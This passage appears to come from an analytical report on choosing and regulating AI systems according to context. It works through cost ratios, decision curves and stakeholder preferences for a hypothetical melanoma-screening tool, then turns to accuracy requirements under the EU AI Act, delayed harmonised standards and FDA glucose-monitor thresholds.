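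The effect also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Both figures come from the same company and the same tools, although the newer repositories also use more modern technology. This difference may help explain conflicting results in earlier research that He and colleagues review. Experiments on isolated tasks found that AI made developers 21–56% faster, while a field study of experienced open-source developers found that it made them 19% slower. Those studies also used different tools, so the reversal cannot be attributed entirely to the setting.

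The two recent studies did not assign AI access at random, and keen or productive developers may have adopted it sooner. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving a random subset of developers access to an early autocomplete tool. Across three companies and 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The two observational studies cover far more capable tools and more stages of the work, but their evidence about cause is less certain.

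### When different values lead to different choices

The executive and the security officer disagree about what matters, even if they accept the same figures. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 755 online workers and 175 AI practitioners to pick the five most important of 12 values. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

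Answers also depended on what the system was for. When fairness conflicted with performance, most people favoured performance for a system that predicts disease or recommends films, and fairness for one that assesses loans or targets advertisements. The groups mostly agreed on some other conflicts. All three put safety ahead of transparency, and privacy ahead of performance.

The survey is weaker evidence about practitioners than about the public, because 156 of the 175 practitioners answered a call on Twitter. The practitioners were also twice as likely as the public to lean liberal, which accounts for about a quarter of the difference over fairness. People's group did little to predict their views. Even combined with the deployment scenario and all the background questions, it explained at most 15% of the variation in how important people thought a value was. A company therefore can't assume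 that one woman, one practitioner and one conservative represent the views of their groups.

The survey also came before ChatGPT, and newer research has mostly addressed different questions. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) examines how practitioners reason about ethical dilemmas, which can't be learned from a list of values. The 2026 British survey on cancer screening is closer to a real decision, since respondents chose between programmes with stated benefits and harms.

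Asking people how many extra false alarms they would accept to find one more melanoma helps show whether their disagreement affects which system they should choose. Patients who would accept 1,000 and doctors who would accept 200 should both choose System A, whereas doctors who would accept only 100 should choose System B. Asking whether safety is important can't separate these groups, because everyone would say yes.

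### How to find out how often decisions change

Existing studies show that context can reverse a choice, but they give no usable estimate of how often it does. Researchers picked closely matched models, compared one tool with none, or studied companies that were unusually keen on AI. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of real purchasing decisions, including easy ones.

Suppose 100 organisations are each about to choose between two systems, with the option of rejecting both. One team of evaluators uses published benchmark scores to recommend a choice. A second team, without knowing the first team's recommendation, makes its own after talking to the people concerned and testing the systems with the organisation's staff. The reversal rate is the share of organisations for which the two recommendations differ. If they differed for 20 of the 100, the true rate would be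 estimated at between about 12% and 28%.

Some of those differences would be noise. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, so a second group of staff might well disagree with the first. The researchers should therefore repeat the local evaluation with different participants in some of the organisations. If two local evaluations disagreed 15% of the time, a 20% disagreement with the benchmarks would be weak evidence that context mattered.

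They would also need to know which recommendation was right. If the organisation could safely run both systems, it could randomly assign them to similar teams for six months and compare them on outcomes that staff and affected people had agreed on in advance. Reporting the results separately for each group would show whether a choice that suited managers had made things worse for customers. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculates the chance that two groups of voters, drawn at random, prefer opposite models in a pair. Researchers could calculate the same statistic for groups of stakeholders, using real results.

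An organisation could then work out whether a local evaluation was worth paying for:

expected benefit = chance of a better choice × gain from it − chance of a worse choice × loss from it − cost of the evaluation

An evaluation that costs £50,000 and has a 5% chance of leading to a better choice, with no chance of leading to a worse one, pays for itself only if the better choice is worth over £1 million more than the original. A hospital choosing a cancer-screening system could easily have that much at stake. An office choosing software to summarise its meetings probably doesn't, and could reasonably rely on the benchmark.

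## How to weigh stakeholders' views and set a threshold

In the melanoma programme, System A detects 190 cancers and raises 9,980 false alarms, while System B detects 120 and raises 998. Patients, doctors and insurers can disagree about whether System A's extra detections justify its extra false alarms. Several methods can turn such views into a choice, and most require an estimate of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

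### From a cost ratio to a decision threshold

Let C (the earlier k) be the number of needless referrals that someone considers as bad as one missed melanoma. A makes about 128 more needless referrals than B for each extra melanoma it finds, so A is better than B when C is above about 128.

The same ratio determines what to do about a single patient. If the patient has a probability p of melanoma, a referral is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected harm, counted in needless referrals, is 1 − p. Sending the patient home has an expected harm of p × C. Referral is better when

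p × C > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + C)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, t. Someone whose C is 99 should refer patients with a risk above 1%, and someone whose C is 199 should refer those above 0.5%.

A ratio of 128 gives a threshold of 0.77%. If A flags everyone B flags, it flags 9,052 more people, of whom 70, or 0.77%, have melanoma. The choice between the systems therefore depends on whether people with that average risk should see a dermatologist. Most patients would find this question easier to discuss than an F-score.

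Thresholds in other parts of medicine are much higher. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending breast samples to an expert, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to about 2.3. A hospital can't borrow a ratio from another disease, because C depends on what happens after an alarm as well as on how dangerous the disease is.

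### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, which medical statisticians introduced in 2006, compares systems across a range of thresholds. It uses a score called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people screened. Since t/(1 − t) equals 1/C, this is the hospital's earlier score divided by n. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the profit of an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the spending, and C gives the exchange rate.

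The table includes two options that need no AI, referring nobody and referring everybody.

| Threshold | C | Refer nobody | System B | System A | Refer everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 0.00119 | 0.00180 | 0.00100 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0 | 0.00115 | 0.00140 | −0.00302 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 0.00110 | 0.00089 | −0.00808 |
| 2% | 49 | 0 | 0.00100 | −0.00014 | −0.01837 |

A's score of 0.00140 at a threshold of 0.5% is equivalent to finding 140 melanomas per 100,000 people without any false alarms. At 2%, A is worse than having no programme, even though it finds 95% of the cancers. Referring everybody is best for thresholds below about 0.01%, A is best from there to 0.77%, B is best from 0.77% to 10.7%, and referring nobody is best above that.

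The formula also gives an acceptance threshold. Suppose a vendor offers a third system with 95% specificity. It would need a recall of at least 82.5% to beat A at a threshold of 0.5%, and just over 80% to beat B at 1%. A system with 83% recall would therefore satisfy two people who disagree about A and B.

Vickers and colleagues call using the curve to choose a threshold a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding. Researchers sometimes find that a model does best between 30% and 40% and then advise patients to act at that level of risk. They should first work out which thresholds are reasonable, based on the harms of each kind of mistake, and then see which system is best across that range. In the prostate example in their guide, using a prediction model is better than performing a biopsy on everyone, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. Vickers and colleagues think such low thresholds would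 be hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but might be plausible for a skin biopsy.

If all reasonable thresholds for melanoma were between 1% and 3%, the hospital could choose B without settling anyone's exact ratio. If they ran from 0.3% to 2%, the best system would depend on whose threshold it used. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes a way to get a single figure by adding up the net benefit over the range. But the result depends on where the range ends, so choosing the range is another way of choosing weights. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5% to 1%, A's net benefit is slightly higher than B's (0.00115 versus 0.00112). If the range extends to 1.5%, B's is higher (0.00110 versus 0.00089).

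Researchers could calculate net benefit far more often than they do. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, decision curves are still rare in that field. In one comparison using a large national database, machine learning had only a modest advantage over the established risk score.

### When stakeholders set limits

Some stakeholders would rather set a limit than name a ratio. Patients who insist on at least 90% recall can accept only A, as before. A clinic that can see at most 2,000 people can use only B, because A would flag 10,170, including false alarms.

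Ignoring the clinic's limit would hurt the patients too. If the clinic used A and saw 2,000 of the flagged people at random, it would find about 37 melanomas, compared with 120 using B. It would find more if A ranked the flagged people by risk and the clinic saw those at highest risk first. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) provides formulas for the benefit that remains under such limits. In one of its examples, a hospital has only three free intensive-care beds, which reduces the value of a model that recommends admissions. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the loss, but each false alarm then does more harm, because it takes a bed from surgery.

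The melanoma programme has four ways out:

- **More capacity.** The clinic would need room for another 8,170 people to use A. Compared with B, A requires about 129 extra appointments for each extra melanoma it finds.
- **A second test.** People flagged by A could take another test before seeing a dermatologist. If that test kept 95% of the melanomas and cleared 85% of the false alarms, the programme would find about 180 melanomas and refer about 1,680 people, which meets both limits.
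- **A different system.** To meet both limits alone, a system with 90% recall would need a specificity of at least 98.2%. The hospital could give vendors that figure as a requirement.
- **No deployment.** If nobody will relax a limit and no better system exists, the hospital can leave the programme unlaunched. Doctors would still find some of the 200 melanomas in ordinary appointments.

The second test looks especially promising, but its figures assume that it works as well on the people A flags as on other patients. If both tests are less accurate on the same unusual moles, it will do worse. It also places a burden on the 10,170 people who have to take it. *Clinical utility and cost modelling of the phi test to triage referrals* studies a similar arrangement for prostate cancer, where a test is used to decide who goes on to imaging. It reports net benefit over a range of thresholds because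 nobody knows the exact risk at which people become undecided about a biopsy.

### Finding out what people prefer

Most people can't state their own C. For *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed ten people after an exercise about cancer diagnosis. All ten knew which mistake they considered worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

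Metric elicitation works out the ratio from people's choices instead. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, proposed showing someone the results of two systems and asking which they prefer. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the person's preferences follow a weighted sum:

score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

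The system that maximises this score flags everyone whose risk is at least a. The weight a is therefore the person's decision threshold, and C equals (1 − a)/a.

The computer then searches for the cut-off whose results the person likes best. It starts with the range from 0 to 1 and asks the person to compare results at the ends, the middle and the quarter points. The answers show which half of the range contains the preferred cut-off, and the computer repeats the comparisons within that half. Hiranandani (2021) notes in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* that three questions per round are enough in practice. Five rounds, or at most 15 questions, narrow the range to a width of about 0.03.

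Ali and colleagues tried this with the same ten people, using results from a model that classified breast samples as malignant or benign. After the search, each participant compared 15 more pairs, chosen at random. The inferred score predicted more than 85% of the choices for nine participants, including all of the choices for three of them, and 73% for the tenth. These results are encouraging, but Ali and colleagues didn't compare them with those of a simpler method, so it is unclear how much the search added. All the participants were between 25 and 28 and had been to university.

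Their answers imply ratios from about 1.8 to 31. In the melanoma programme, the two highest ratios would favour B. The other eight were 7 or lower, which would mean rejecting both systems, because even B is worth its false alarms only if the ratio is above 8.3. Eight out of ten people are unlikely to oppose melanoma screening that strongly. The respondents were judging a different task, in which about 35% of the samples were malignant, and some said the comparisons would have been easier with a description of how each mistake would affect a patient.

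The search would also need to be more precise for a rare disease. A range of 0.03 is too wide to distinguish a threshold of 0.5%from one of 1%, and those two thresholds lead to different choices between A and B. Four more rounds would narrow the range to about 0.002. The display would also have to change, because the study showed results per 100 patients and the melanoma programme has only one cancer per 500. Hiranandani recommends showing results for more patients so that people can tell similar systems apart.

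### Choosing what to weigh

A ratio between two mistakes is useful only if those mistakes are the right things to measure. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework to help researchers who analyse medical images choose metrics. A large international group of experts developed the framework over several rounds of surveys and discussion. The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", which records the purpose of the analysis and the properties of the data and the system's output. For melanoma, the fingerprint would record that the cancer is rare and that missing it is worse than a false alarm. The framework then uses the fingerprint to guide the user to suitable metrics and describes their pitfalls.

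The experts demonstrated the framework on a range of biomedical problems. This shows that researchers can apply it, but not that using it helps patients. The framework is also a guide for people who already know what they want from a system. A hospital can use it to choose a metric other than plain accuracy, but not to determine the value of C.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage process for evaluating recommender systems. Song recommendations on a streaming service, for example, affect musicians and record labels as well as listeners. The stages are to identify the stakeholders, find out what they value, turn those values into metrics, and combine the metrics if a decision requires it. Stakeholders check the metrics before anyone relies on them.

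For example, a musician may value a community of fans. Evaluators could count the people outside the musician's existing audience who played a recommended song to the end, then divide by the size of that audience. A singer with 1,000 fans and 50 such listeners would score 0.05. The measure doesn't favour stars or beginners simply for their size, although a star may not care about a low score.

Burke and colleagues describe several ways to combine the metrics:

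| Strategy | What it does with the melanoma table |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Chooses A or B according to C |
| Hard limits | Rejects A, B or both |
| Soft limits | Ranks the systems by the more important measure first |
| Distance from the Pareto frontier | Can't separate A and B |
| Learning from experts' comparisons | Estimates C from their choices |

The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system dominates. A, B and the system that always answers "no" are all on it, so their distance from it is zero.

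Limits also have a practical drawback. In *Beyond Personalization*, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) point out that methods for optimising one goal while limiting the loss on others become exponentially more complex as the number of limits grows. This matters more to a company trying to build every stakeholder's limits into its software than to a hospital comparing two finished products.

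Burke and colleagues have not tested their process in a working organisation. Their hypothetical examples show how evaluators could turn a value into a metric, but not whether the resulting systems serve people better.

### Combining different ratios

When several people each give a ratio, the way the hospital combines them can change which option the result favours. Suppose C is 20 for a clinic manager, 50 for an insurer, 100 for a GP, 200 for a patient and 1,000 for a patients' representative. The average ratio is 274, which favours A. But if the hospital first converts each ratio to a threshold, the average threshold is about 1.7%, which favours B.

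The median, or middle value, avoids this problem. The middle ratio is 100 and the middle threshold corresponds to it, so both favour B. The median is also harder to manipulate. If the representative claimed a ratio of 5,000, the average would rise to more than 1,000, but the median would stay at 100.

Majority voting gives the same answer here. It can't produce a cycle, because everyone's preferences are single-peaked along a line from referring nobody, through B and A, to referring everybody. The median person's preferred option therefore beats every other option.

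Many decisions have no such order. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues developed WeBuildAI in 2019 with a charity that collects surplus food and decides which organisation receives each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their own views by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing rules. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that, for every new donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A recipient gets one point from each model for every other recipient ranked below it.

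Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the resulting system distributed food more fairly. Building it also revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been making decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can bring a system's outputs closer to local values. It also warns that people tire of being consulted if nothing changes. The project involved only one charity, so it can't show how well the approach works elsewhere, particularly where stakeholders are competitors or have much less time to take part.

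Under the Borda rule, as in benchmark rankings, adding a system to the list can change which of the others ranks higher. In the melanoma example, B beats A by three points to two when they are the only systems listed. Now add System E, with 94% recall and 89% specificity, which is worse than A on both measures. The three people with the lowest ratios rank the systems B, A, E, and the other two rank them A, E, B. A gets seven points, B gets six and E gets two. A's vendor could therefore win the contract by also offering a weaker version of its own product, even though B would still win a direct vote against A.

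Stakeholders can also disagree about the right answer to an individual case, and so about what counts as a mistake. Whether an online comment is toxic depends partly on who reads it, yet developers usually train a model on the majority's label. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a comment. A moderator chooses the make-up of a jury of annotators, for instance by giving more seats to groups that are often harassed. The software then selects annotators who fit that make-up, predicts their labels and combines them.

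When the researchers asked moderators to choose juries, the moderators' choices changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the membership of a jury matters, but not that the new classifications were better. A model also predicts each juror's label, and its predictions may be poor for members of a small group because it was trained on few of their labels. Jury learning would be less useful for diagnosing most moles, since a biopsy usually settles whether a patient has melanoma. It could help with borderline cases on which pathologists disagree.

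### Harms that resist a common scale

All these ratios assume that a missed cancer can be compared with a number of wasted appointments. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this assumption is itself a value judgement, because it implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. Some people find that comparison wrong, and others find it meaningless.

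As defenders of the single number point out, choosing between the two systems means accepting or refusing a trade-off that involves more false alarms. But the buyers may have chosen without a ratio in mind, simply because they had to choose.

Philosophers use small improvements to tell these situations apart. Suppose a doctor can't choose between A and B. If the doctor considers them exactly equal, the doctor should prefer a slightly better version of A, with 100 fewer false alarms, to B. If the doctor still can't choose between the improved A and B, the doctor didn't consider the original two equal, and no single value of C describes the doctor's view. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure.

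A range of ratios can still be useful here. Suppose the doctor is sure only that C is between 50 and 300. This rules out referring everybody, which is best only when C is above about 9,000, and referring nobody, which is best only when C is below about 8, so A and B remain. But adding the second test described earlier to A beats B whenever C is above about 8, and beats A alone unless C is above about 890. Vickers and colleagues recommend subtracting the burden of a test from its benefit. Even if ten of the second tests were as bad as one needless referral, the combination would be the best option for any C from about 25 to 790, which includes the doctor's whole range.

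The doctor could therefore choose the combination without deciding how many wasted appointments are as bad as one missed cancer. When no option is best across the whole range of ratios, the hospital needs another reason to choose, and inventing a ratio would only hide that need.

### Preferences that change with the question

People may also give different answers to mathematically equivalent questions. A patient might want a referral only if their risk of melanoma were at least 5%, which implies a C of 19, and then say that a programme should accept 500 false alarms to find one more melanoma. The first answer favours B and the second favours A. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that their search can tolerate some errors in people's answers, but a preference that depends on the wording is different from an occasional error.

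This instability matters only if it changes the choice. Someone whose ratio varies between 200 and 800 always prefers A. If a patient's ratio varies between 19 and 500, the evaluator can point out the conflict, explain what each answer would mean for the programme, and ask again. A follow-up a few weeks later would show whether the revised answer lasts.

Burke and colleagues argue that discussion shapes people's values as well as revealing them, especially in public settings. A patient who hears how long the clinic's waiting list is may accept fewer false alarms, and a clinic manager who meets someone who was diagnosed late may accept more. These can be good reasons to change one's mind, but a confident consultant may also talk a patient out of a reasonable view. To tell these cases apart, the hospital could privately record each person's ratio before and after the discussion, along with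 their reasons for any change.

### Keeping the disagreement

Sina Fazelpour and Will Fleisher think developers are too quick to dismiss disagreement. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025), they warn of "perspectival homogenization", in which part of the development process suppresses different points of view without good reason. They argue that this can be unfair, particularly to marginalised groups, and can also make a system worse, because the people who disagree may have noticed something that others missed.

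For example, suppose a patient with dark skin in the melanoma programme rejects System B, and the committee records a very high C and outvotes the patient. The patient may have the same ratio as everyone else but doubt that B detects 60% of melanomas on dark skin. The hospital should test this, because it is a factual question. Taking the median of the five ratios would have hidden the reason for the objection, and a higher value of C would not have fixed the problem.

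Fazelpour and Fleisher offer a framework for deciding when disagreement is likely to be useful, whose perspectives to include, how to organise the task, and how to record the differences that remain. They don't want developers to preserve every disagreement. They support the framework with philosophical argument and research into how groups reason, not with a trial involving AI developers. The melanoma example suggests that the case for disagreement is strongest when people have different knowledge. When they have the same information but value the outcomes differently, further discussion may not improve the decision, and melanomas grow during the delay.

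The hospital can decide and keep the disagreement on record. If it buys B, it can publish the five ratios, the reasons behind them, and the fact that two of the five people preferred A. It can also state what would lead it to reconsider, such as a larger clinic, a cheap second test, or evidence that B misses more cancers in one group of patients.

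## Who should decide what is acceptable

The hospital in the melanoma example can choose only from systems whose manufacturers consider them good enough to sell. Before the hospital sees any figures, each manufacturer has picked the test patients, metrics and minimum scores. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates these decisions but leaves most of them with the manufacturer. Hospitals, patients and regulators could each claim a larger role in making them.

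### What "an appropriate level of accuracy" means

High-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the legal text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*. These systems fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, and would include the rail company's hiring tool. The second covers products that already need an outside safety check under EU product law, and would probably include a melanoma detector because it is a medical device.

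Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point to the Commission's instructions to the bodies writing technical standards for the Act, which define accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was built for. This differs from the statistical meaning. The system that always answers "no" is right about 99.8% of people in the melanoma programme, but it wouldn't meet this definition because it can't detect melanoma. Whether System A or System B would meet it depends on what the manufacturer intends the system to do.

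Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to list its metrics, justify them for that system, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. The provider must also give buyers the metrics and accuracy levels in the instructions for use. In most cases the provider then assesses its own compliance, though some products need an independent assessment. National authorities monitor systems on the market, and fines can reach €15 million.

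An organisation that uses a system, such as the hospital, is a deployer. It must follow the instructions and monitor how well the system performs. The hospital can refuse to buy a system with 60% recall, but Article 15 doesn't make it responsible for setting the acceptance threshold.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* divides compliance checks into those with a yes-or-no answer and those that need judgement. An inspector can easily establish whether a provider has documented its error rates, but has to judge whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use, and the Act gives no number for comparison.

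### A delayed law and a missing standard

Providers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. The delay is 16 months for the hiring tool and a year for the melanoma detector.

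One reason for the amendment was the late arrival of harmonised standards, the technical documents that translate the Act's requirements into practical steps. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to use them but have a strong incentive to. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it counts as compliant unless a public authority can prove otherwise. The committee that writes a standard can therefore greatly influence what is acceptable.

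The accuracy standard is at an early stage. The committee originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, but that number now belongs to a standard on transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. It still lists Part 2 under the old title, above a summary that describes transparency, so a developer looking for the accuracy draft could easily order the wrong document.

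Some related work is further along. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists the quality management standard as published. According to LSD's *prEN 18281*, a draft on evaluating computer vision systems, which could be useful for melanoma detection, was open for public comment from March to May.

Even when finished, the accuracy standard is unlikely to set a minimum recall for melanoma. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and document metrics but leave value judgements to providers.

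### Four choices that look technical

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such judgements in any assessment of accuracy. They involve selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and setting thresholds.

Selecting a metric already implies a view about which errors matter. Plain accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. A common alternative, balanced accuracy, is the average of recall and specificity. In the melanoma programme, one missed cancer lowers recall by 1/200 and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/99,800, so balanced accuracy treats a missed cancer as

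(1/200) / (1/99,800) = 499 times as bad as a false alarm

A developer who switches from one metric to the other therefore changes the ratio from 1 to 499, perhaps without consulting a doctor or patient. The switch also reverses the ranking, since System A scores 92.5% on balanced accuracy and System B 79.5%.

Annex IV requires accuracy figures for relevant groups, but it doesn't explicitly require providers to break a combined score into its parts. If a provider reports only F1 and the score is low for patients with dark skin, an inspector can't tell whether the system misses their cancers or raises too many false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the reasoning behind the group figures may also apply to separate metrics, but no court has tested this interpretation of the law.

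Test results depend on who is in the test data. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps characteristics such as sex and age in the same proportions in the training and test sets. This becomes difficult when several characteristics matter at once. Two sexes, five skin tones and four age bands make 40 groups, so a test set with 200 melanomas would have an average of only five per group. A developer can balance each characteristic separately and still have almost no older women with dark skin. Keeping all of a patient's photographs in either the training set or the test set better shows how the system will handle new patients, but it makes other features, such as the type of camera, harder to balance.

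Results are also less certain for small groups. If a system finds 190 of 200 melanomas, its recall is 95%, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%. If it finds 19 of the 20 melanomas on dark skin, its recall in that group is also 95%, but the interval runs from about 76% to 99%.

The provider then has to set a threshold. If it requires an estimated recall of 90%, the system passes for everyone. If it requires the lower end of the interval to reach 90%, the system passes overall but not for patients with dark skin. If the system is compared with doctors instead, someone still has to choose between the average doctor and the best one, and decide whether the system must outperform that doctor on every metric.

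### One detector in three jobs

The threshold also depends on the job. As in the earlier hospital example, a tool that replaces a dermatologist needs to meet a higher standard than one that supports a GP. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add a third job, sorting a queue, for which a tool may be acceptable even if it is less accurate than the existing procedure.

Suppose 1,000 people are waiting to see a dermatologist, 60 of them have skin cancer, and the clinic sees 100 people a week. If the clinic sees them in random order, those with cancer wait five weeks on average. Now suppose a tool with 80% recall and 73% specificity moves 300 people to the front, including 48 of the 60 with cancer. Those 48 wait an average of 1.5 weeks and the other 12 wait 6.5 weeks, so the overall average is

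(48 × 1.5 + 12 × 6.5) / 60 = 2.5 weeks

The tool halves the average wait, and a dermatologist still sees everyone. If it replaced the dermatologist, nobody would examine those 12 patients. Even when it only sorts the queue, they wait a week and a half longer than they would without it, and they might reasonably object if they knew.

The provider decides which of these jobs is the intended purpose, so it also influences how high the standard is. A company whose detector isn't good enough to replace a dermatologist could sell it for sorting queues. This is reasonable if hospitals use it only for that, but a hospital under pressure might start sending home the people at the back of the queue. Its duty as the deployer to follow the instructions should prevent this.

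### Robust against what?

Article 15 requires robustness as well as accuracy, and *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds that robustness depends just as much on context. A robust system keeps performing well when conditions change, but an evaluator has to know which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, precision matters most, because showing one harmful video is worse than hiding several harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may care more about recall.

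Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a network that looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network to recognise signs of tuberculosis using chest X-rays taken in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. A network could pass either test and fail the other. The first test is relevant to a laboratory concerned about tampering, and the second to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

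Both studies measured robustness by comparing the AUROC before and after the change. The AUROC reflects only how patients are ranked, so this comparison would miss the effect of a new scanner that raised every patient's score equally and triggered far more alarms at the clinic.

The people planning the standards have been inconsistent about how specific the standards should be. The Commission's research centre wants a few general requirements that are also clear enough to apply to a particular use, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies leaves more room for field-specific specifications. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and terms, and more detailed standards for each field, listing the likely disturbances and suitable tests. Providers could suggest new methods through a shared repository,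 so that the guidance goes out of date less quickly.

This is a sensible division of labour, but nobody has tried it. The general standards are already late, and writing another set for every field would take more experts and time. Providers might also suggest tests that their own products pass, so somebody independent would have to review the repository.

### Four possible decision-makers

The AI Act currently relies mainly on the provider to decide what is acceptable and document its reasons. The provider knows the system best, usually has the most test data, and can change its methods faster than a legislature can change a law. It is also a single company that an authority can hold responsible. Its main weakness as a judge is that it wants to sell the product. A company can look at its results before justifying a threshold just below them. Regulators could make this harder by requiring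 providers to record and date the threshold before the final test.

The deployer knows things the provider doesn't, such as how many appointments the clinic has and what happens to patients the system clears. If the provider published recall and specificity at several decision cut-offs, the deployer could choose a suitable one. But a single hospital would struggle to check the provider's figures. If it screened 10,000 people a year, it would expect about 20 melanomas, and finding 19 of them would be compatible with a true recall of anywhere from 76% to 99%, as in the earlier example. The hospital would also need to follow up the people the system had cleared to know how many melanomas there were.

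The people affected by a system have a strong claim to help decide what is acceptable, because they live with the system's errors. Context specification is one way to involve them before anyone chooses a metric. In the EU, their formal influence is limited and comes mostly through the writing of standards. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that 17 partner organisations, including groups that represent trade unions and equality bodies, can comment on the committee's drafts, but only countries vote. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* is part of an inquiry into how open this process is.

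Pressure to finish the standards could reduce that influence further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. The law firm CMS reports that these include fewer stages before publication and a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. It also reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

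A seat on the committee wouldn't give patients much control over a melanoma threshold, since the general standard probably won't include one. They would have more influence in discussions with the manufacturer or the hospital. But patients disagree with each other, and a manufacturer that sells across Europe can't consult the patients of every clinic. It would have to choose representatives, and a few articulate volunteers may not share the priorities of the people who are hardest to reach.

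The remaining option is for a regulator to set one minimum threshold for every company. This gives some protection to buyers who have no statisticians. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds "cannot work" under the AI Act because the uses it classes as high-risk are so diverse.

### A regulator that does set numbers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set numerical minimums for one class of medical device. Integrated continuous glucose monitors use a sensor under the skin to estimate the blood glucose of people with diabetes every few minutes, and they can send the readings directly to an insulin pump. They are not usually sold as AI, but they present regulators with a similar problem, because software turns an indirect signal into an estimate that people or machines act on. When the FDA authorised the first one in 2018, it set performance limits for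 the whole class, which are in section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. These are four of them:

| Monitor's reading | How close it must be to the blood test | Share of readings that must be that close |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 15 mg/dL | More than 85% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | More than 70% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | More than 80% |
| Any | Within 20% | More than 87% |

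The lower end of the confidence interval must exceed each minimum, so a manufacturer can't pass because of a lucky result in a small trial. The FDA also ruled out some errors altogether. In the manufacturer's study, the monitor may never show more than 180 when the blood test shows less than 70, since a pump could then give insulin to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low.

The FDA's rule for glucose monitors shows that a regulator can fix a threshold, but not that one threshold could cover every use in the AI Act. The FDA's task was easier because every reading can be checked against a trustworthy blood test, the monitors all do much the same job, and doctors know what happens when a reading is too high or too low. Even so, the FDA needed several thresholds, because the same error is more dangerous at some glucose levels than at others. The rule also doesn't show that patients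 do better than they would if the FDA had judged each monitor individually.

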